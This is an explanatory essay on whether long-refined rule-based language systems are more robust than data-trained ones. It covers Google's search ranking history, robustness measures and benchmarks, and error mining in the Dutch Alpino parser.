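# Data scale or long refinement: what makes a language understanding system robust

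## The claim and the systems it compares

Natural language processing is the part of computer science that deals with programs for human language, such as those that search text, translate it, work out the grammar of a sentence or answer a question. For decades developers built most of these programs by writing rules. From about 1990 they increasingly had programs learn patterns from collections of text, and since about 2018 most new systems have started from a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values) trained on a sizeable part of the written web. Some of the older systems have stayed in service for many years, and their maintainers have corrected them many times.

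Some engineers draw a lesson from this history: an older language-processing algorithm that people have corrected again and again for years is more robust than a newer one trained on massive data. A robust system keeps its accuracy when inputs differ from those its developers built or trained it on, as when a program made for newspaper prose has to deal with medical reports. Refinement, the other term the claim depends on, means repeated rounds in which developers find a system's errors and change its rules, features or settings. Set out as an argument, the claim has three premises and a conclusion:

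1. Each round of refinement removes failures.
2. Removing the failures that developers have observed also prevents failures that nobody has observed yet.
3. Training on massive data does this less well.
4. So the older system, with more refinement behind it, is the more robust.

The claim depends mostly on whether fixing observed failures also prevents unobserved ones. A developer who adds a missing word to a dictionary fixes only that word. If she instead notices that the program mishandles every question beginning with "whose" and writes a rule for such questions, she also fixes sentences that no user has typed yet. Years of refinement could consist mostly of either kind of repair, and we can't tell which from the number of years. A contributor to the online discussion *Humans are very reliable agents* raises a similar doubt about AI in general, that engineering for reliability might produce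 systems that almost always behave safely but still fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated.

There is a known reason to expect trouble with massive data. A trained model often relies on a proxy, a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in the training examples. *Why Robustness Is Key to Deploying AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a sudden change in the world can break the link between proxy and answer, and the model cannot detect the break. But CSET counts machine translation and web search among the applications best suited to machine learning, because fresh data keep arriving and no single decision carries high stakes. The third premise is therefore more plausible for a model that its developers train once and do not update.

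Others believe the opposite of the claim. In an interview excerpted in *Better understanding through big data* (2007), Peter Norvig of Google preferred statistics to hand-crafted grammars and lexicons, and called the statistical approach "cheaper, faster, more robust". He had also been telling audiences that with ten times more training data, the worst algorithm overtakes the best. A 2001 paper by Michele Banko and Eric Brill, which is the starting point for *Intuition & Data-Driven Machine Learning* (2011), presents a similar idea. So experienced people have claimed robustness for both kinds of system.

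### Kinds of system

In the sentence "She ate the pizza with a fork," the words "with a fork" could describe the eating or the pizza (as in "the pizza with olives"), and a program that analyses the sentence has to determine which.

In a rule-based system, people write the linguistic knowledge. An English grammar has one rule that lets a phrase such as "with a fork" attach to a noun and another that lets it attach to a verb. Both rules apply here, so the program returns two analyses. It has no basis for choosing between them unless someone has added a rule about tools and verbs. If the dictionary lacks one of the words, or the grammar lacks the construction, the program may return nothing.

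A data-driven system gets its linguistic knowledge through training, which fits parameters, the adjustable numbers in a formula, to text or labelled examples. Suppose annotators have marked which phrase belongs to which word in tens of thousands of sentences. Given "ate the pizza with a fork", a program trained on those sentences will favour linking "with a fork" to "ate" rather than to "pizza", because most similar phrases in the examples were marked that way. Such a program will usually return some analysis for any string of words, even a nonsensical one.

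Hybrid systems combine the two. The hand-written grammar proposes both analyses of the pizza sentence, and a trained component picks the more likely one. Search engines often divide the work differently. According to Towards Data Science's *When to use a machine learned vs. score-based search ranker*, most search engines with a trained ranking model also keep a few manual controls, such as blacklists and forced rankings, so that engineers can quickly fix an egregious result.

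Before training a network for any particular task, developers pretrain it to predict the next word in a text. They give it "She ate the pizza with a", have it predict what follows, and adjust its parameters according to the error. They repeat this over an enormous amount of unlabelled text. They can then adapt the network to a task with far fewer labelled examples than it would otherwise need. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network pretrained in this way, on very large amounts of text, to predict the next word or word piece. If a user types "She ate the pizza with a fork" and then asks what she ate with, the model continues with "a fork", although nobody built a component for deciding what "with a fork" belongs to. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. In the government's antitrust case against Google, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in its *Memorandum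 Opinion* (2025) that by September 2025 tens of millions of people were asking chatbots for information they had once looked for through a search engine, though it thought chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines.

### What "longer-tuned" can mean

People who call a system longer-tuned may have any of four things in mind, and the claim changes with each.

The simplest measure is calendar age, the years since the first version. A system can keep ageing while engineers refine it less, as happened with part of Google's search engine. Google scores how well a page fits the topic of a query, and engineers worked on that score continuously for years. Work then slowed about five years before an engineer, Hyung-Jin Kim, described it to an expert witness in the antitrust case, according to the notes in the Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim*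 (2025). Age can also make refinement harder. Towards Data Science warns that a good engineer may need months to understand the intuitions built into a complex hand-tuned ranker, and that this usually gets worse as the ranker gets older.

In the strict sense, the amount of refinement is the number of human corrections. Pandu Nayak, a Google search executive, described the routine when he testified in the same case in 2023. According to the summary in *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*, paid raters score the results for a sample of queries (he gave 15,000 as an example), and engineers then examine the low-scoring queries to find out what the system is missing. How many such rounds fit into a year depends on how fast experiments run, and Norvig boasted in 2007 that Google could get an answer in two hours where others took two days.

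Developers can apply this routine to learned systems as well as hand-made ones. In *The Practice of Machine Learning*, Norvig (2019) described realistic development as repeatedly evaluating, debugging and modifying models, and made fun of the idea that one collects labelled data, applies deep learning and takes the profit. In *Lessons learned developing a practical large scale machine learning system*, Tong (2010) described Seti, a Google learning system that his team had been refining for several years. He also recommended using several orders of magnitude more training data wherever data are abundant. Seti combined long refinement with massive data, so it fits neither side of the claim's comparison.

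In machine learning, "tuning" usually means only a search over a model's settings. A computer tries many values and keeps those that score best on examples set aside for testing them. The search may take an afternoon, and nobody has to look at the errors. Even Google's "hand-crafted" signals, which are numbers that describe a page or its match with a query, rely partly on automatic fitting. Kim explained that engineers put the data for a signal through a curve, often an S-shaped one, and work out where its threshold should lie. In the extreme case an engineer picks the midpoint by eye, but for most signals Google runs a regression, a standard statistical method for fitting a curve to data.

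Finally, a new system inherits the improvements its field has made to its methods. If those improvements count as tuning, the newest system is often the one that has been tuned longest. BERT, a pretrained network that Google put into its search engine in 2019, was new then, but it came after decades in which researchers had found out what did not work in earlier networks and language models.

Comparisons of old systems with new ones seldom separate these factors. A typical comparison sets a hand-written grammar from the 1990s against a recent neural network trained on web text. The two differ in age, amount of hand-written knowledge, quantity of data and type of model, and any of the four could explain why one performs better.

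Anand Rajaraman, an investor who taught data mining at Stanford, ran into the same difficulty with an example meant to favour data. *More Data Usually Beats Better Algorithms* (2019), first posted on his blog in April 2008, describes two student teams that tried to predict how people would rate films. One team built a very sophisticated algorithm on the ratings that Netflix had supplied. The other used a very simple algorithm, added film genres from the Internet Movie Database, and got much better results. Rajaraman concluded that adding independent data usually beats designing a better algorithm. But the teams differed in both algorithm and data, and the second team added a new kind of information rather than more ratings. Separating the effects would require running both algorithms with and without the genre data.

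### Google's ranking formula

The clearest real example of the belief comes from web search, where a program has to find the pages that answer a query of a few words. In May 2008 Rajaraman reported on his blog what he had learned from Norvig, by then Google's director of research. The post centered on whether machine learning models are prone to catastrophic failure, a question that ArnoldIT's *Keeping Google AI in Touch with Reality* (2008) repeated on 25 May.

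*Machines versus humans at Google* (2008) quotes Rajaraman's account at length. Google first selected the documents that contained the user's keywords, then ranked them with a formula that engineers had made by hand from 200 precomputed signals. The problem seemed to Rajaraman well suited to machine learning, since 200 inputs is a manageable number and Google had plenty of training data from its users and paid raters. Norvig told him that Google's best learned model was "as good as, and sometimes better than" the hand-made formula on Google's own quality measures. Google still used the hand-made formula to rank the results users saw. According to KDnuggets' *New Poll* (2008), it also ran the learned model in parallel.

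Norvig suggested two reasons. One was hubris, because the experts who had created the formula believed they could do better than a machine. The other was that the search team feared a learned model might make catastrophic errors on searches very different from its training data, and thought the hand-made formula was less susceptible to them. These last two beliefs are the claim's second and third premises, and the people who held them had a great deal of experience and a working alternative.

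The two systems performed roughly equally where they were measured. The team worried about unforeseen queries, but Rajaraman gave no figures for those, so the formula's greater robustness was the team's judgement, not a finding. His report is also second-hand. In June 2008 the writer Chris Anderson attributed a remark about models to Norvig, who called it a made-up quotation in *All we want are the facts, ma'am* and said it contradicted what he had told Anderson. Norvig's point had been that a computer might as well learn a model quickly from data instead of a person deriving one laboriously. In the ranking case, then, he was probably passing on his colleagues' worry rather than his own opinion. The worry also did not extend to everything Google did with language. Its engineers had used statistical learning to suggest better spellings since 2001, as an early employee recalls in Google's *A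 decade in deep learning, and what's next*.

The hand-made formula, like the learned model, used data on a large scale, drawing on the whole web. Rajaraman himself attributed Google's early success to two additional sources of data, the links between pages and the text of those links. Navboost, a signal that stores which results users clicked for each query, dates back to at least 2005, according to Nayak's testimony. The learned model and the formula apparently had much the same information and differed mainly in whether a person or a fitting procedure set the weights, which makes this a cleaner comparison than most.

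Seven years later, Google added a learned component where its search team had expected trouble. Clark (2015), in *Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines*, reported that the new system, RankBrain, helped with the 15 percent of daily queries that Google had never seen before. RankBrain represents words as vectors, which are lists of numbers, so that the search engine can match an unfamiliar phrase with phrases of similar meaning. Within months it had become the third most important of hundreds of signals. Clark also reported that when Google's engineers and RankBrain guessed which page the search engine would rank first, the engineers were right 70 percent of the time and RankBrain 80 percent. This test measured agreement with Google's own ranking, not how often either would make serious errors on unusual queries.

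Google added more neural networks in 2018 and 2019 and kept its older algorithms running beside them, according to Google's *How AI powers great search results*. For example, when someone typed "pziza", the search engine could at first only look for pages with the same misspelling. Engineers then coded patterns for common typing errors, and now a trained model proposes the correction.

After adopting RankBrain, Google was still reluctant to rely on learned models for all of search. Amit Singhal, the head of search who approved RankBrain, hesitated to go much further because learned models were unpredictable and hard to inspect, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?*. Nayak testified in 2023 that handing everything over to deep learning would be "risky" and would make the system very hard to control. Kim said in 2025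 that almost every signal apart from RankBrain and its successor DeepRank was still hand-crafted, so that engineers know what to fix when something breaks. Ease of repair is an advantage, but it differs from robustness, since a system that is easy to fix can still fail often on unusual inputs.

The Department of Justice's notes of another interview, *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), describe a problem closer to the one feared in 2008. RankEmbed, a learned system that finds pages by comparing vectors, is fast and does well on common queries but can do poorly on rare ones. Google found that combining learned signals with traditional ones gave better results, so its search engine is a hybrid. Nayak added that the company was rethinking search from the ground up, with LLMs in a more prominent role.

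## How robustness is measured

Google's search team believed that the hand-made ranking formula was more robust than the learned model. To test this, the team would have had to choose a set of unusual searches and a way to score the results. Either choice can change which system looks more robust.

### Three kinds of test

Researchers can test a system on inputs that differ from its training text for ordinary reasons, such as a new subject, a new group of users or a later year. Such a difference is called a natural distribution shift. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) looked for it in requests that real users had sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They sorted the requests by month, user group and place. Then they trained small language models on requests from one place, say Tokyo, and tested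 them on requests from another, say California. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each model's answers with those of an otherwise identical model trained on requests like those in the test, and picked the better ones. The models with the mismatched training lost 73 percent of these comparisons on average, whereas two equally good models would each lose about half of those that don't end in a tie. The loss rate doesn't measure how far accuracy fell, because a model can lose most comparisons by a small margin.

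A second approach is to alter an existing test question without changing its meaning, for example by adding a typo or an extra space, or by paraphrasing it. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) did this to six multiple-choice tests, grouped the changes by type and recorded the largest drop in accuracy in each group. Typos and other word-level changes lowered the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.5 points on average and that of OpenAI's GPT-5 by 9.3 points, although GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Paraphrases lowered Claude's accuracy by only 0.4 points. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and a language model may reword a question in a way that makes it easier for other models too.

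Average accuracy can hide a good deal of instability. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models several wordings of each question. On school mathematics problems, OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 scored 1.5 points higher when they took its most frequent answer across all wordings instead of its answer to the original one. Yet the two answers differed for 12.7 percent of the problems, so gains on some problems had made up for losses on others. They therefore also report two stricter and looser shares:

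best-case accuracy = questions answered correctly in at least one wording / all questions

strict accuracy = questions answered correctly in every wording / all questions

Strict accuracy falls as a test adds wordings. If a model has an independent 90 percent chance of being right on each of four wordings, it gets all four right only 66 percent of the time. Strict scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of wordings.

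Romanou and colleagues measure the same instability as a share of variance. They score each answer 1 or 0 and split the variation in these scores into a part due to some questions being consistently harder and a part due to the same question coming out right in one wording and wrong in another:

brittleness = variance due to wording / total variance

Wording accounted for more than a quarter of the variance in the commercial models and about half in most of the open-weight models. This share can be high even when the drop is small. If few questions are consistently hard for a model, little variance remains, and wording can account for most of it.

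Studies differ on how much changes to test questions affect the ranking of models. In *Brittlebench*, a single type of change altered the order of six models in 63 percent of cases. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), most models lost accuracy on paraphrased questions, but their order stayed largely the same. The results are compatible because the 63 percent includes cases where only two neighbouring models swapped places, and it covers harsher changes than paraphrase.

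The third kind of test involves an adversary, who searches for an input that produces an error. Attack programs do this automatically by replacing words or letters until the answer changes. The usual measure is:

attack success rate = correctly answered inputs that an edit turns into errors / all correctly answered inputs

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, found that the attack success rate had exaggerated the danger, because the edits often changed the right answer as well as the model's. They tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. For three of five attack programs, the edits changed the right answer in about 40 percent of examples. They then counted an attack as successful only if the right answer stayed the same and a separate detector missed the edit. Against GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI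 model, the success rate of a program called TextFooler fell from 94.9 percent to 6 percent. This drop overstates the strength of the defence, because they had trained the detector on TextFooler's edits.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another because the tests change different things. Medical reports contain unfamiliar words and constructions, mostly spelled correctly. A typo keeps the subject and grammar the same but makes a familiar word unrecognizable. A rule-based system with a large medical dictionary could do well on the reports and still return nothing for "pateint". A spelling corrector would fix that typo but would not help with a drug name missing from the dictionary. Adversarial tests differ from random ones because they search for failures. A system that handles 99 out of 100 possible typos will do well on random ones, but an attack program can try all 100 and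 find the one that fails.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether robustness on one kind of test carries over to another. Among image-recognition models with special training or extra data, robustness to artificial corruptions such as noise and blur correlated only weakly (0.24) with robustness to a newly collected set of photographs, and robustness to adversarial edits had almost no correlation with it (−0.05). Language models can show a similar mismatch. Gupta and colleagues report that models trained on one collection of sentence pairs did well on pairs from another source. But on ANLI, a set that people wrote to fool such models, the best model they tested got only 50 to 66 percent right, depending on the part of the set.

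### From accuracy to a robustness score

The simplest measure is accuracy on out-of-domain inputs, and someone who has medical reports to process mostly needs this number. It does mix robustness with general quality, since a better system tends to score higher everywhere. Other measures therefore compare it with accuracy in the home domain, the kind of text on which developers built or trained the system:

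absolute drop = home accuracy − out-of-domain accuracy

relative increase in error = (out-of-domain error − home error) / home error

Error here is the share of wrong answers. For parsers, the programs that work out the grammar of a sentence, Plank and van Noord, in *Grammar-driven versus Data-driven*, proposed a measure that combines several domains, which they call average domain variation:

adv = (w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

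Δᵢ is the parser's score in domain i minus its home score, and wᵢ is the number of words of test text in that domain, so larger domains count for more. A negative result means the parser scores worse, on average, outside its home domain.

These comparisons have a common weakness. A system that is right half the time at home has less to lose than one that is right 95 percent of the time, and may look robust only for that reason. Taori and colleagues tried to correct for this. They took 78 image models with no special robustness training and plotted each as a point, with home accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the shifted test set on the vertical one. The points lay close to a straight line once they had rescaled both axes with the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). This function stretches the scale near 100 percent, where a rise from 98 to 99 halves the errors. The line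 gives β(x), the shifted accuracy one would expect of an ordinary model with home accuracy x:

logit(β(x)) = a · logit(x) + b

The fit determines the slope a and the intercept b. Effective robustness is how far a model f lies above or below the expected value:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is home accuracy and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted set. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, no matter how much accuracy it loses.

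A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Taori and colleagues found that image models trained to resist adversarial edits had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with neighbouring video frames. But for one common model design, this training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average. To catch such cases, they also report relative robustness, τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), which is the difference in accuracy on the shifted data between a model f′ with the special training and the same model f without it.

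Suppose two parsers, A and B, have newspaper text as their home domain. A developer tests them on 30,000 words of medical reports and 10,000 words of travel guides.

| Measure | System A | System B | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home accuracy | 95% | 85% | A |
| Accuracy on medical reports | 86% | 81% | A |
| Accuracy on travel guides | 94% | 85% | A |
| Out-of-domain accuracy, weighted by words | 88% | 82% | A |
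| Absolute drop | 7 points | 3 points | B |
| Relative increase in error | 140% | 20% | B |
| Average domain variation | −7 | −3 | B |
| Effective robustness, first line | −2.5 | +8.1 | B |
| Effective robustness, second line | +4 | +2 | A |

System A is more accurate on every text, but its error rate rises by 140 percent, from 5 to 12 percent, while System B's rises by only 20 percent, from 15 to 18 percent. Average domain variation here equals the absolute drop with a minus sign, because both use the same weights.

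Effective robustness depends on which ordinary systems are used to fit the line. Suppose one set of ordinary systems gives half as many right answers per wrong answer on new texts as on home texts. System A gives 19 right answers per wrong one on home texts, so its expected ratio on new texts is 9.5, or 90.5 percent accuracy. It reaches 88 percent, which is 2.5 points below expectation. The same calculation predicts 73.9 percent for system B, which reaches 82 percent, or 8.1 points above expectation. Now suppose the line is fitted to a second set, in which systems with A's home accuracy get 84 percent on the new texts and those with B's get 80 percent. Measured against this line, A is 4 points above expectation and B is only 2 points above.

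Parser A is the better choice of the two because it makes fewer errors on all three kinds of text. The drop matters more to someone who knows only a system's score on its home domain and wants to know how far to trust it elsewhere. Effective robustness is harder to apply to the systems in the claim, because a decades-old hand-written grammar may not belong to any group of ordinary systems, and an LLM trained on much of the web has no clear home domain.

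### How a ranking reversed

Plank and van Noord found a reversal of this kind with real parsers for Dutch. Alpino is a hybrid system with more than 800 hand-written grammar rules, while MST and Malt are data-driven. They trained MST, Malt and the component that chooses among Alpino's analyses on the same 7,136 newspaper sentences. They tested the parsers on Dutch Wikipedia articles and on the Dutch Parallel Corpus, which covers 13 domains ranging from science to finance. They scored each parser by the percentage of words it linked to the right word with the right grammatical label.

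On the second corpus they compared their own measure with the plain standard deviation of the scores across domains:

sd = √(((s₁ − m)² + … + (sₙ − m)²) / (n − 1))

where sᵢ is the score in domain i and m is the mean of the n scores. A high standard deviation would suggest that a parser is sensitive to the domain.

| Parser | Average domain variation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Malt | +0.40 | 1.20 |
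| Alpino | +0.22 | 1.05 |
| MST | −0.27 | 1.14 |

Malt looks the most robust by average domain variation and the least robust by standard deviation. Plank and van Noord call the two rankings completely opposite, a slight exaggeration, since Alpino stays ahead of MST in both. Malt's rank changes because the standard deviation leaves out the home score. A parser that improves by one point in one domain and by four in another has a higher standard deviation than one that loses exactly two points everywhere.

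Average domain variation has its own defect, because gains in some domains cancel losses in others. On the Wikipedia articles, Malt's average was close to Alpino's, although Malt's results varied more than twice as much. The difference in robustness between Alpino and Malt was not statistically significant. Malt also had the lowest accuracy of the three in every domain, so it resembles system B in the invented example.

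A few unusual texts can change such results. In *Improved statistical measures to assess natural language parser performance across domains*, Plank tested parsers on 95 Wikipedia articles, including three about cycling races that consisted mostly of lists of past winners. Alpino and Malt did very well on these three, while MST had its lowest scores there. Plank also compared accuracy with perplexity, which is high when a statistical model of the newspaper text predicts an article's words badly. For Malt, the correlation between the two was 0.04 with the three articles and −0.57 without them.

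### Tests of single abilities

An overall score doesn't show what a system gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapts the software engineering practice of testing what a program does without looking at how it works inside. In its method, CheckList, the tester lists the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and writes up to three types of test for each.

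A minimum functionality test uses many short sentences with known answers, generated from a template. In "I didn't love the food", little besides the negation is difficult, so an error suggests a problem with negation. Google's commercial program for classifying text as positive or negative failed on 76.4 percent of these sentences. An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as the place name in a message to an airline, and the output should stay the same. Google's program failed 20.8 percent of the time. This test measures only sensitivity to irrelevant detail and needs no labelled answers, but a program that labels every text "negative" would pass. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. When the testers added phrases such as "You are lame." to messages, Google's program rated 34.6 percent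 of them noticeably more positive.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested two pretrained networks, BERT and RoBERTa, on recognizing duplicate questions. Both had about 91 percent accuracy on the standard test. But BERT wrongly labeled 98 percent of pairs like "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" as duplicates, and RoBERTa mislabeled 34.4 percent. These pairs all come from a few templates, so the 98 percent shows that BERT had this defect but doesn't measure how often users would notice it. Larger models do better but still make these errors. Gupta and colleagues ran similar tests on 19 models with over 89 percent accuracy on this task, and the weakest got only 51 percent of the CheckList examples right.

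In one CheckList trial, the team behind a commercial sentiment analysis program used CheckList on it and found many new bugs, although they had already tested the program extensively and customers were using it. This result is directly relevant to the claim that refinement removes failures nobody has observed.

Contrast sets isolate something narrower. Matt Gardner and colleagues, who introduced them in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), start from one test example and collect others very close to it, some with a different right answer. For a parser, "She ate the pizza with a fork" and "She ate the pizza with olives" could form such a set. A parser that always links the "with" phrase to the verb gets the fork right and the olives wrong. On an ordinary test it might do well, if most such phrases there belong to verbs. Gardner and colleagues therefore count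 a set as passed only if the system gets every example in it right:

contrast consistency = sets with every example correct / all sets

Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, on contrast sets. Its consistency was much lower than its accuracy on the original examples. Some of this gap is expected, because consistency requires getting every example in a set right. Comparing Flan-T5 with earlier models on the same sets is more useful. It improved a lot on some tasks, but on others its accuracy rose without a comparable gain in consistency.

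### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models can get the same test score and still behave differently in use. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, attribute this to what they call underspecification. A training procedure usually selects for accuracy on examples held back from the same data, and many different models meet this requirement equally well. The procedure doesn't determine which of these models it produces, and the result may depend on the random seed, a number that sets a network's initial parameters and the order of its training examples.

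In one experiment, researchers trained 50 image models with the same data and design, varying only the random seed. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but on blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted ones the spread in accuracy was far larger, by orders of magnitude on some tests. A similar pattern appeared in models pretrained on 300 million images when the researchers varied only the seed of the final training stage. In language models based on BERT, the seed affected how much a model relied on links between gender and occupation.

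A comparison between an old parser and a single trained network might give a different result if someone retrained the network with another random seed. Averaging several training runs gives a fairer estimate of how well the method performs, and Gupta and colleagues averaged three in their out-of-domain tests. But a buyer gets one model, which may be better or worse than the average. Two hand-written grammars with the same test score can also differ on sentences outside the test, even though they have no random seed.

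### Faults in the tests themselves

Developers may have already used the test material, or something very similar, while developing a system. Google had trained Flan-T5 on the training portions of all but one of the datasets involved before Gupta and colleagues tested it on contrast sets. Its scores may therefore overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar tasks. Outsiders often can't tell what text an LLM pretrained on web text has already processed.

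Long refinement can also cause this problem. Alpino's developers spent years studying its analyses of large collections of text and using what they found to extend its grammar and dictionary. If those collections included encyclopaedia articles, Wikipedia was not entirely new to the grammar, even though the trained component had learned only from newspapers. Plank and van Noord excluded from the training data about 1,500 sentences that people had made up while developing the grammar. This gave all the parsers a clean newspaper baseline, but it could not remove what the developers had learned from those sentences.

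Reference answers are another source of bias. Annotators produced them for both of Plank and van Noord's test corpora by correcting Alpino's own output. Where two analyses were defensible, a corrector had little reason to change Alpino's, and MST or Malt would then lose a point for choosing the other. Plank and van Noord acknowledge a possible slight bias, but point out that a single set of annotation rules avoids a major source of error in an earlier comparison. MST and Malt also received Alpino's part-of-speech tags, labels such as noun or verb, which raised MST's score by 3.4 points on a separate test. The data-driven parsers therefore relied partly on the hand-written system, which makes the comparison less clean.

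Similarly, LLMs now both supply training data and help evaluate models. Seegmiller and Preum trained their models on answers written by OpenAI models and used another OpenAI model to judge the contests. Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4 to check whether an edit had changed the right answer, and estimated that GPT-4 was wrong 10 to 20 percent of the time.

Some scores omit inputs that a system cannot process. Coverage, the share of inputs for which a system returns any analysis, is often a weak point of hand-written grammars. Plank cites a study of English parsers by Zhang and Wang in which the English Resource Grammar did much worse on longer sentences, because it often returned no analysis for them. Alpino suffers less from this, since it guesses at unknown words and returns partial analyses when it can't find a full one. If one counts missing analyses as errors, the score becomes:

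accuracy on all inputs = coverage × accuracy on covered inputs

Suppose a grammar covers 95 percent of newspaper sentences and 70 percent of sentences in medical reports, and gets 90 percent of the covered sentences right in both. A tester who scores only covered sentences will see no drop, but accuracy over all sentences falls from 85.5 to 63 percent.

Chatbots can leave a question unanswered too, and Faghih and colleagues graded such responses separately on two sets of factual questions. On one set, GPT-3.5's most common grade across wordings differed from its grade on the original wording for 21.8 percent of questions. It answered only 9.1 percent correctly in the original wording, and "correct" was its most common grade for only 6.8 percent, so at most 15.9 percent can have changed to or from a right answer. The remaining changes must have been between a wrong answer and no attempt, which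 a count of right answers would miss. Whether a missing answer is as bad as a wrong one depends on the use. Someone searching the web may lose little from a poor result, while a hospital may prefer no analysis of a report to a wrong one.

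## What years of refinement do to a system

When a hand-written grammar has no analysis for a sentence, the developer learns that the grammar or the dictionary is incomplete. Alpino's developers followed a routine built around such sentences for years. Their results help test the claim's first two premises, that each round of refinement removes failures and that it also prevents failures nobody has observed yet.

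### One round of repair

Grammar developers often write a list of sentences to test the parser on, but such a list contains only the problems they thought of. Treebanks, which are collections of sentences with correct analyses, also contain unexpected problems, but they are small, so they miss many rare words and constructions. Van Noord (2004), in *Error Mining for Wide-Coverage Grammar Engineering*, therefore used unannotated newspaper text. His method needs to know only whether the parser, Alpino, found an analysis of the whole sentence. He counts a sentence that Alpino can analyse only in pieces as a failure.

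In the autumn of 2002 he had Alpino parse 2.9 million sentences of at most 20 words, a job that would have taken a single PC about 100 days. It failed on 8.6 percent of them. The next step gives each word w a suspicion score, which de Kok, Ma and van Noord (2009), in *A generalized method for iterative error mining in parsing results*, write as:

S(w) = C(w | error) / C(w)

C(w) is the number of times the word occurs in all sentences, and C(w | error) is the number in failed ones. A harmless word should score about 0.086, the overall failure rate. A word that occurs only in failed sentences scores 1. Van Noord ignored words with fewer than five failures, since these could be due to chance.

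Sequences of words get scores in the same way. Alpino could parse more than 90 percent of the sentences with the Dutch preposition "via", but none with "via via", which means "by a complicated route". A longer sequence goes on the list only if it is more suspicious than every shorter sequence inside it. The 2002 run produced a list of about 65,000 words and sequences, and a developer then had to work out what was wrong with them. The faults varied a good deal in how many sentences a repair would affect:

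| Fault | Suspicious sequence | Sentences a repair affects |
|---|---|---|
| Program splits sentences in the wrong place | ", roept" (", yells") after a quotation ending in "!" | All quotations of this form |
| Wrong dictionary entry | "de kaft" ("the cover"), listed with the wrong gender | Those with this noun |
| Missing dictionary entry | "aan te klikken" ("to click on"), then a fairly new verb | Those with this verb |
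| Fixed expression with old grammar | "God zij" ("God be") | Those with a few set formulas |
| Missing grammar rule | "Wij Nederlanders" ("We Dutch") | Those with any similar pronoun and noun |

Most of the problems were incomplete dictionary entries.

The simple score has a weakness, because a harmless word can turn up in failed sentences by bad luck. Sagot and de la Clergerie proposed a remedy in 2006, and de Kok and colleagues extended it to longer sequences. It divides the suspicion for each failed sentence among the words in it:

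share of word j in failed sentence i = S(word j) / sum of S over all words in sentence i

new S(word) = average of the word's shares over all its occurrences

In a sentence that the parser handled, every share is zero. The program repeats the two calculations until the scores stop changing.

Suppose a dictionary lacks the verb "googled". The parser fails on "Ann googled" and "Bob googled" but handles "Ann slept", and "Bob" occurs nowhere else. The simple score is 1 for both "googled" and "Bob". The iterative method starts by giving each word in a failed sentence half of the suspicion, so "googled" and "Bob" average 0.5 and "Ann" averages 0.25. In the next round "googled" gets 0.5 / 0.75, or two thirds, of the suspicion in "Ann googled", and its average rises to 0.58. Because of that higher average, it gets more than half of the suspicion in "Bob googled" in the following round. Each further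 round shifts more suspicion to "googled", the word that needs repair.

After a repair, developers have to check that they haven't broken anything else, which software engineers call regression testing. Van Noord did this by monitoring Alpino's accuracy on a treebank. The developers of the English Resource Grammar, a hand-written grammar of English, store sets of test sentences with the analyses that earlier versions produced. After a change, they parse the sentences again and examine the differences. For many sentences, an annotator has also recorded the right analysis as a series of small decisions about which phrase belongs where, and the developers can reapply most of these decisions automatically to a new version's output. These tests help preserve earlier improvements, but they don't show how well the grammar handles sentences outside the stored sets.

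### Newspapers that nobody had mined

When Van Noord ran the improved parser in January 2004, it failed 43 to 49 percent less often than in 2002 on the three newspaper collections he used both times. On *Volkskrant* articles from 1997, for instance, the failure rate fell from 8.4 to 4.8 percent. This supports the first premise, at least for failures to find any full analysis.

Van Noord also parsed two collections that were not in the first round. Alpino failed on 4.5 percent of sentences from the newspaper *Trouw* and 4.9 percent from a later year of *Volkskrant*. If the developers had only patched the sentences they had looked at, these rates should have stayed near the old 8.6 percent. The second premise therefore held for new articles of a familiar kind. He had no 2002 figures for these two collections, but the failure rates for the five in the first round were all within half a percentage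 point of each other.

A full analysis may still be wrong. Accuracy on the treebank rose steadily between May 2003 and May 2004, so the gain in coverage apparently did not reduce accuracy. It is unclear how much the repairs contributed to that rise, because in the same period the developers also greatly improved the trained component that chooses among analyses.

Unfamiliar kinds of text are a harder test of the premise. Several years later, de Kok and colleagues ran Alpino on 7 million sentences from Dutch Wikipedia and 67 million from newspapers in Flanders, where written Dutch differs slightly and for which nobody had adapted the grammar. Alpino failed on 8.4 percent of the Wikipedia sentences and 9.2 percent of the Flemish ones, roughly the rate for Dutch newspapers before the repairs. The comparison is loose because van Noord had left out long sentences, which are harder to parse. Still,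 it suggests that refining Alpino on Dutch newspapers improved it less on other text than on more Dutch newspapers.

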